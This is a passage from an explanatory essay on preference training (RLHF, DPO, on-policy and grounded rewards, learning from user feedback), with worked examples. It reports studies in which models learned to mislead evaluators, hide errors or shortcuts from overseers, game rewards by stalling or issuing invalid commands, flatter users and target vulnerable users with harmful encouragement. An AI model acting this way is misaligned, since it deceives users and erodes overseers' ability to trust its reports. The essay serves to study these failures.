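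For example, suppose the sleep assistant has a third possible answer, a string of gibberish that appears in none of the comparisons. The gibberish starts with a probability of 10%, and A and B start with 45% each. If 73 raters in 100 choose A and β is 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A is 7.39 times as probable as B. That is true if the probabilities are 79.3% for A, 10.7% for B and 10% for gibberish, and also if they are 8.8%, 1.2% and 90%. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of A to B. If the model sampled its own answers, it would produce gibberish nine times out of ten in the second case, and the KL penalty would push it back toward its starting probabilities.

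Song and colleagues turned this into a hybrid method, HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to the recorded pairs and uses the model's own samples only to limit how far it drifts from the starting model. Neither a person nor a reward model scores these samples. HyPO still beat DPO at summarising posts and on general chat benchmarks, so a model can benefit from its own outputs even without new judgements of them.

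### Why fresh samples help when they contain no new information

The benefit is puzzling if we think of training as a way of passing on information. In the standard recipe, all the reward model's information about the raters comes from the same comparisons that DPO uses directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that sampling from the model cannot create new human preferences, and that going through a reward model can only lose information. They also prove that the offline and on-policy routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same set of preferences as the policy.

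In their experiments, however, on-policy training did better than offline training. The researchers trained models to summarise posts and used the DPO loss for both methods, so that only the training summaries differed. In on-policy training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model had the same starting point and the same human data as the offline model. The win rate for on-policy training, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. A round of on-policy training also improved models that had already been through offline DPO, with no further human input.

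Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why on-policy training outperforms offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the results, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples just make the optimisation easier. Their results best supported the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and on-policy training then searches only among policies that are good by some such rule. Offline DPO has the harder task of learning to write directly from the comparisons.

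This explanation predicts that the advantage will vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tried two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the gain fell to about 1%. They also scored summaries by their word overlap with a particular human summary, instead of by preferences. A judge would then need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. On-policy training brought no gain in this case. The explanation passed two tests it could have failed, which counts in its favour, though all the experiments used summarisation and a single family of models.

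Newer comparisons mostly confirm the advantage of fresh samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline DPO, DPO on fresh samples and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores groups of answers to the same prompt. The two methods that used fresh samples performed about equally well and clearly beat offline DPO, on tasks with and without an automatic check. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Occasional updates to the model that generates the answers worked almost as well as continuous ones.

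Not every model learns more from its own answers, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that Llama-3 did so throughout, Zephyr did so only after a round of training on answers it had not written, and Phi-2 always learned more from answers it had not written. A model that rarely writes a good answer may gain little from comparing its own attempts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes preference training on a model's own answers as mainly reshaping what the model already does, since it can learn only from what it produces.

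*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses training in which each new batch of the model's answers gets new preference labels. As the model improves, its next batch contains better answers to compare, whereas offline training is limited to the information in its original dataset. The new information comes from the labels, and the model's samples only determine which answers get labelled.

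### Which methods meet the condition

On-policy RLHF meets the first condition, and DPO on other models' answers does not. Some methods fall in between. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts answers from a recent version of the model as on-policy, and describes developers who generate a batch of them before training to avoid running a judge during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) similarly has a research agent make several attempts at each task, then uses DPO to train it on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. The agent acted, but it did not act again as it improved, so its data went out of date, as the copied Atari network's did.

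Even full on-policy training brings in no information from outside the text if the reward model stays fixed. If the raters wrongly believed that a glass of whisky helps people sleep through the night, the assistant could write a million new answers and the reward model would not correct the error.

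## Feedback given before the consequences and feedback given after

Someone who followed the advice to drink whisky and then lay awake from three in the morning could correct the raters' mistake, because they know how the advice turned out. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues against training on human preferences based on this difference in when feedback is given. It calls a rating a prejudgement if the rater gives it before the action has had its consequences. An expert who approves a health assistant's advice on reading it is prejudging it, since nobody has followed it yet. A grounded reward comes from what happens afterwards. For a health assistant, it could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity, and for a language tutor, it could be the student's exam results.

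People can supply grounded rewards as well as prejudgements. An expert who rates a cake recipe prejudges it, but someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. So does someone who reports how much their head still hurts after taking medicine the assistant recommended. Machines can also do both. The AI judge in Constitutional AI prejudges answers, whereas a wristband that records sleep measures a result.

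For some outputs, the distinction hardly matters. A rater who laughs at a joke has already experienced its intended effect, and the raters in the backflip experiment saw whether the simulated robot landed. The distinction matters when the value of an answer depends on what happens later, as with recipes, medical advice and computer programs.

In those cases a prejudgement is a forecast. Silver and Sutton remark that RLHF uses human experts in place of value functions, which are a learner's estimates of how much reward will eventually follow from a situation. A forecast can be better evidence than a single result. For example, a sleep specialist's opinion of a tip may be more reliable than a report from one user who had a noisy neighbour that night. But rewards correct a value function over time, as they did the active Atari network's estimates, whereas no result corrects the raters' forecasts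 in RLHF.

A reward can also come after the action and still measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes health metrics and exam results, but also sales and likes. A like is a real event that follows the assistant's answer, but it mostly records approval, so a sleep assistant trained on likes could go wrong much as one trained on raters' choices could. The essay suggests leaving the choice of signals to the user, who might ask for help with fitness. A neural network would then turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust how it combined them based on the user's reported satisfaction.

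### Two sleep tips under both rewards

Suppose the sleep assistant can give only two tips. Tip A is a soothing bedtime routine, and tip B is a strict wake-up time, which sounds like a chore. Raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, but A helps 30% of the users who try it and B helps 60%. (The figures are invented.) The assistant starts by giving each tip half the time, and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.5.

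Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference means that A's reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The alternative is a reward of 1 for each user whom the tip helps and 0 for each user whom it does not, which averages 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The formula for the best policy then gives:

preference reward: odds of A to B = exp(1.39/0.5) = 16 to 1, so A gets 94%

grounded reward: odds of B to A = exp((0.6 − 0.3)/0.5) = 1.82 to 1, so B gets 65%

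Before any training, the assistant helps 45% of its users. Preference training lowers this to 32%, while training on the grounded reward instead raises it to 49%. The grounded reward has a smaller effect because the two tips' rewards differ by only 0.3, compared with 1.39 in preference training. Lowering β to 0.1 strengthens both effects. The assistant trained on the grounded reward now gives tip B 95% of the time and helps 59% of users, while the preference-trained one almost always gives tip A and helps 30%.

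The grounded reward takes longer to collect and is noisier. A rater can compare two tips in a minute, but a user has to try one for several nights and may sleep badly for unrelated reasons. If only ten users tried each tip, tip A would have about a 12% chance of helping at least as many users as tip B.

### The ceiling argument

Silver and Sutton argue that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a model can achieve. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

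1. Preference training rewards an answer according to how raters judge it.
2. Raters judge it before seeing its results, so they can credit only the merits that they recognise in advance.
3. Some of the best strategies have merits that raters do not recognise.
4. Training makes answers with low rewards less probable, however well they would have worked.
5. So the model cannot discover better strategies that raters undervalue.

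They support this with historical examples. An agent that learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by invoking spirits, and one from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each explanation by running experiments, and raters at the time would have marked down the later theories. AlphaZero, which was rewarded for winning, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

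The narrow conclusion in step 5 holds for a fixed group of raters whose opinions don't change. The KL penalty keeps an undervalued answer from disappearing, so tip B still appears 6% of the time in the example. But preference training cannot distinguish tip B from an unpopular tip that really is useless.

The essay also concludes more broadly that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This assumes that people can recognise only what they already know how to do, which is false for many tasks. Karpathy's paperclip poems are one counterexample, and a mathematician can check a proof that they would never have found. If raters can recognise success, their choices can guide a model's search well beyond anything they could have produced. The limit is therefore what people can recognise, which varies a lot between tasks and is much higher for backflips than for sleep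 advice.

Pooling the judgements of many raters might also raise the ceiling, but it removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. But in the sleep example, each rater picks the more effective tip 20% of the time, and the majority of eleven such raters would pick the worse one about 99% of the time.

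Raters may also know different things. One who knows about caffeine and another who knows about morning light could together reward an answer that neither could have written, which puts the ceiling above any single rater's knowledge. But the raters who know most can be outnumbered. The 80% preference for tip A could come from four people who always choose the soothing routine and a sleep doctor who always chooses the wake-up time. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the doctor's choices as noise and scores A higher by the same 1.39. Developers could give the doctor's choices more weight, but they would need some record of whose advice had worked to know that the doctor deserves it.

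A model could also explain its answers. Raters who see no point in a strict wake-up time might change their minds after reading a good argument for it. That would raise the limit on what the model could learn from raters, provided that training made the model better at arguing for true answers than for false ones.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks that allowed approval and correctness to be measured separately. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, then picked one answer and argued for it. Several readers with no time limit had already determined which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve hard problems, which had an average of about 34 tests each.

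The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from ChatBotArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For the programming task they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reasonably imitated human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly written two or three easy tests of their own.

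Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they earned more if they were right. Their approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. They also accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
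|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so an easier set of questions cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not make less effort either. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both models, spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, and tested those programs a little more.

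RLHF had also changed the outputs. Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to notice, for example when it started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to spot.

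Wen and colleagues also ran the training with correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and when the model was wrong, it misled evaluators far less often. Reinforcement learning itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem.

The results fit the worry about prejudgement, but the timing of the feedback was not the main problem in either task. In the reading task, the correct answers also came from people who read the text, but they had more time. In the programming task, the reward was grounded, because the programs actually ran and passed the two tests, but it covered too few of the consequences. More time would have helped these evaluators, but raters of sleep tips cannot learn how many people tip A helps by studying it for longer.

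### Results that the rater cannot see

Waiting until after the action doesn't help if the rater cannot see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a software agent that installs programs while a person reads its log. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log shows a successful driver installation and then nothing, the person cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or tried something else, failed and hid the error. The analysis models the person as assigning a probability to each explanation.

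Some invented values show how this can distort training. Suppose that the agent has installed the driver and could now attempt a second installation, which works half the time. Success is worth 3, failure is worth −5 because it damages the system, and stopping is worth 0. An attempt is worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop. The person always sees a success in the log, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a log with nothing after the driver hides a failure, and so scores it at −0.5. The average scores are:

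stop after the driver: −0.5

attempt with errors visible: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1

attempt with errors hidden: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.25

Training on these scores would teach the agent to make the attempt and hide the errors. A more suspicious rater would not solve the problem. If the rater assumed there was a failure behind every such log, the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors, but an agent that honestly stopped would score −5, and making the attempt would still look better. The rater needs a log that shows the errors.

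Something similar happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

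In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about them, although the run was small and was not used for any production model. The penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them, and made the reasoning less useful for finding out how the model had reached its answer.

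### Rating after a simulated outcome

The most direct way to test the effect of timing is to have the same judge give feedback at a different time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The shop has three items in each category, and the chatbot can see a table of their prices and features. The customer cannot see the whole table and has to ask the chatbot, for example when they need a television with 8K resolution.

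In ordinary RLHF, the judge compares two conversations as soon as they end. In RLHS, the judge gives feedback only after the customer has decided whether to buy something and found out whether the purchase meets their requirement. Using real customers would have been slow and left some of them with the wrong television, so a large language model played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three similar tasks, which were shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

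They measured how well each customer really did with a simple score:

U = 0 if the customer buys nothing

U = −1 if the item does not meet the requirement

U = (lowest price of a suitable item) / (price paid) otherwise

A customer who pays 1,000 dollars when an 800-dollar television would have met their needs scores 0.8. As the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but their average score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

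Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the service twice, once straight after the conversation and again after learning whether any purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
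| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

From the first row alone, the chatbots seem about equally good. The effect also went beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50, although the last two models had trained only on the shop.

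The explanation that the researchers give concerns whose beliefs determine the feedback. Straight after the conversation, the customer can only estimate how good the purchase will be:

immediate feedback = average value of the purchase, over what the customer now believes about the item

hindsight feedback = average value of the purchase, over what the simulator predicts about the item

The chatbot's claims affect the customer's beliefs, so it can earn a better rating by exaggerating. Its claims cannot affect the simulator's predictions as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation. Even a simulator that is wrong about the television makes the same mistake whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

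The comparison is clean because the judge was the same in both conditions and only the information about the outcome differed. But people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have discovered the mistake. The study with real people also covered only the shop.

Shopping is easy to simulate because the facts that decide the outcome are already in a table, but no such table exists for sleep tips. A language model that simulated the user's nights would have to rely on what people have written about sleep. If most of them believed that whisky helps, its simulated users would sleep well after drinking it, whether or not real users would. Hindsight simulation can remove the reward for misleading people, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model can learn about questions that nobody has answered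 yet. For example, somebody has to try both tips to find out that tip B helps twice as many users as tip A.

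## Whether human judges are part of the world the model learns from

Training on raters' choices teaches the sleep assistant something about raters, who are part of the world, even if it teaches little about sleep. The best case for calling RLHF interaction rests on this. A person who reads two answers and picks one can count as an environment, because the model's answers affect the choice but cannot dictate it. Dogs learn from their trainers' approval, and children learn table manners from their parents' smiles and frowns, even though those manners are right mostly because other people approve of them.

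Silver and Sutton, who criticise training on prejudgements, accept part of this. In a footnote they say that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience but its experience includes people. They add that an animal communicates through the same senses and muscles it uses for everything else, whereas a chatbot has a special channel for exchanging text with people. A dog that sits on a thistle learns about thistles whatever its trainer thinks, but the reward in RLHF contains only the human's judgement. The argument from dogs and children therefore shows at most that RLHF is interaction with people, and only if people are there to react while the model learns.

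### Three loops

How far human judges are part of the world the model learns from depends on which of three training loops developers use. In the standard recipe, the policy trains against a fixed reward model that stands in for human raters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how long such a reward model remains reliable. They split their raters' comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used the first to train a language model and the second only as a check. The two gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the first gave higher scores. Both had learned from the same pool of raters, so the extra reward probably came from quirks of the first reward model rather than anything people liked.

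Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also tried a second loop, with fresh ratings collected at intervals. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the latest models. At each turn they saw two answers, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there. About once a week, for around five weeks, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and language model, and gave the new language model to the crowdworkers. They started afresh each time instead of continuing to train the same model, so people's reactions to one model were used to train its successor.

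The fresh ratings seem to have helped. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from conversations with the original model, while the other was an even mix from three stages of the project, including the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix, but the mix also included answers that an early reward model had selected, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers' ratings of the improving models also did not match the reward models' predictions, which the researchers could only discover by collecting new ratings.

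The third loop uses the reactions of ordinary users to a deployed model. The table compares all three with the conditions of interaction.

| | Fixed reward model | Rounds of fresh ratings | Users of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner acts itself | Yes | Yes, if we count successive models as one learner | Yes, if it trains on its own conversations |
| What it observes next depends on its action | Only the score | Yes, when raters hold conversations with it | Yes, when users reply or act on the answer |
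| The signal comes from the action's effects | Only from a predicted judgement | Yes, from its effects on raters, after a delay | Yes, from its effects on users |

The standard recipe is therefore interaction with a prediction of people, and the other two loops can be interaction with people themselves.

### What the judgement is about

Interacting with people teaches a model about other things only as far as people's reactions depend on those things. If a parent asks for an explanation of sleep that a ten-year-old can follow, the outcome is whether the child understands it. Likewise, an apology meant to soothe a friend succeeds if the friend is soothed. But if the parent asks how much sleep a ten-year-old needs, the parent's satisfaction with the answer is merely evidence that it is right.

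That evidence can be weak even when checking would be easy. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honest answers, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although they could have found this out by clicking on them.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters' judgements can have. Under extension, raters try to answer as the developers would. Under evidence, they provide information about facts, which may be about the world or about a community's views. Under authority, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system should behave. The roles differ most when developers disagree with the raters. Developers can overrule raters under extension, but they should treat evidence as a reason to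 reconsider, and they have a reason to comply with an authority even if they remain unconvinced.

These roles also call for different people and different checks. Developers who want raters to extend the developers' own views should hire people likely to reproduce those views, and can test them against answers the developers have written. Developers need raters who know the subject if they want evidence about facts, and a representative sample of the public if they want authority. Agreement between raters is a good sign on factual questions, but raters who represent a divided public can be expected to disagree.

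The raters' judgement is itself the outcome only when they have the authority to decide the question. A representative group could decide how blunt the sleep assistant should be about bad habits, but whether whisky helps people sleep does not depend on what most people think. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting judgements on each in the way that suits it. A single overall comparison combines them. A rater who picks the soothing routine may like its tone, believe that it works, or both, and the reward model is trained on the same label in each case.

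### Ratings that change when the answer does not

Some ratings may not be caused by the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two public datasets in which the same people had scored identical or similar items. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply. Another gave two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the requests differed mainly in technical wording. When the same person scored two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 about 17% of the time.

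The greeting cannot explain the difference between 10 and 100, because it was the same each time. Averaging many ratings would remove random influences, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

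Both datasets use numerical scores, which Ziegler and colleagues had avoided because people struggled to give them consistently. People may be more consistent when choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better, but less so on questions of value, such as whether an answer about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive.

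Working conditions could also influence many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change which answers people favour. They propose a test but have no results yet.

### Accepted and rejected code

Users of a deployed model often need its answer for something, so what they do with it can be more informative than an opinion. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average:

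0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, though the actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so the model learns from reactions to its own recent suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they used the editor equally often. Most of the improvement apparently came from leaving out suggestions programmers would have rejected. The model learned something useful about programmers by interacting with them.

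Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way and can release an improved version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues count the programmer as part of the agent's environment, along with the computer that runs its commands, and find the programmer much harder to simulate. In a live comparison, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit that remains has usually been through some use or testing, so keeping it is closer to a real result than approving it on first reading.

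The agent also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks that it would probably fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code that it had not written. The developers noticed that edits were falling and changed the reward. In both cases the agent was interacting with real users, but it could learn only from the reactions that Cursor counted.

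### Hearts and thumbs

A tap on an approval button is weaker evidence about results than an edit that stays in the code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta on the heart symbols that users attached to about one message in a thousand. They fitted a reward model to a million past messages and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts, about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

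Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still writing. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

The reward model was a good predictor of people. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. But Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Its training data came from real reactions to real answers, and what it learned from them was mostly which messages people like. (The chatbot itself trained against this fixed reward model, so users supplied the data and the final test but did not react during training.)

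A similar signal contributed to a well-known failure at OpenAI. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

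The warning signs before the release were faint. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered. But users' first reactions were a poor guide to how the model would do in wider use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The developers saw the later evidence and withdrew the model, but the model itself did not learn from that evidence.

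### Finding the users who reward bad answers

Training on user feedback can also make a model treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with language models playing the users, because an experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. These simulated users rated the answers of a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, had it talk to more users, and trained it again.

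The chatbot behaved well at first in almost all of the tests, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In one test it had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another test, which resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, because the simulated users rewarded support for their plans.

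The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them. It encouraged their plans while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

The formula for the best policy in RLHF helps to explain why such a small minority matters. Suppose that vulnerable users score encouragement 1 point above a warning, everyone else scores it 1 point below, both answers start at 50%, and β is 0.5. (These figures are invented.) If the model cannot tell the users apart, only the average counts:

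average advantage of encouragement = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

odds of encouragement = exp(−0.96/0.5) = 0.15 to 1, so everyone gets it 13% of the time

If the conversation reveals who is vulnerable, the two groups become separate problems:

vulnerable users: odds = exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 to 1, so they get encouragement 88% of the time

everyone else: odds = exp(−1/0.5) = 0.14 to 1, so they get it 12% of the time

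The 2% no longer appears in the calculation. A smaller group gives the model fewer chances to learn, but the best policy towards that group stays the same.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to target because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer. They mention one exception, Bai and colleagues' set-up, in which raters talked to the model and could reveal things about themselves. A conversation meets the second condition of interaction better than an isolated rating, but it also gives the model more information about how to influence a particular person.

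The researchers' safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tests. In the booking test, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would reward such answers, but it is good evidence that training can find those people if they exist.

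### What users write back

A written reply can explain what was wrong with an answer, but a heart or thumb rating can't. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, users tried again with some feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers had a smaller model use the feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. Ten people compared the trained model's answers with the original model's and preferred the new ones 72.6% of the time. Most of the measured improvement disappeared when the researchers didn't filter out poor rewrites.

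Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use replies without rewriting anything. They calculate how the reply would have changed the probability of each token in the original answer:

learning signal for a token = log[π(token | conversation and reply) / π(token | conversation)]

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of "water" after "YES" from 80% to 10%. The signal is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, so training makes the extra word less likely next time. If the user instead replies with something unrelated, such as a question about arithmetic, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

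Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a chat-quality benchmark from 49.3% to 51.9%. But the users in these conversations, and in the ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues used, were replying to other models, so this training fails the first condition, just as DPO on other models' answers does. Kleine Buening and colleagues also let models learn from their own conversations with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time. The model soon switched to the opposite style when the user's tastes were reversed.

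Users' replies can also contain facts about things other than their tastes. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in mathematical solutions without correcting them. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated comments were unusually reliable because they were based on human checkers' labels for each step. A programmer who pastes in an error message can be just as reliable, because the message comes from running the code.

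Learning from live users is therefore interaction with people, and it can bring in facts that they have discovered. But it mainly teaches the assistant how people react, because most reactions come soon after the answer and depend on what the user can see by then. Someone who likes the soothing bedtime routine can give it a heart before going to bed. The assistant can learn that the routine didn't work only if the same person comes back in the morning, connects the bad night with the advice and says so.

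## What grounding means and what a body adds to it

A user who complains about a sleepless night remembers lying awake, while the assistant receives only a sentence about it. Long before chatbots existed, people asked whether a system that handles only words can mean anything by them. Most discussions of this question start with the example of a dictionary.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one unknown word and finds only other unknown words, then looks those up without learning what any of them means. In English, it would be like finding "pillow" defined as a cushion for the head and "cushion" as a kind of pillow. A learner who already spoke another language might work out the meanings by using what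 they know about the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. Someone learning a first language this way would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thinks they could not succeed.

He compares this learner to a program that manipulates symbols only by their shapes. The symbols mean something to the people who read them, as the words in a book do, but not to the program. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them.

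Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. A learner that has seen horses can tell one from another by comparing the shapes they cast on the eye. It then has to learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys and giraffes, so that it can correctly name a horse it has never seen. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this if it received feedback about the names. The learner can then learn new words from descriptions that use words it already knows. If it can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could identify a zebra at first sight.

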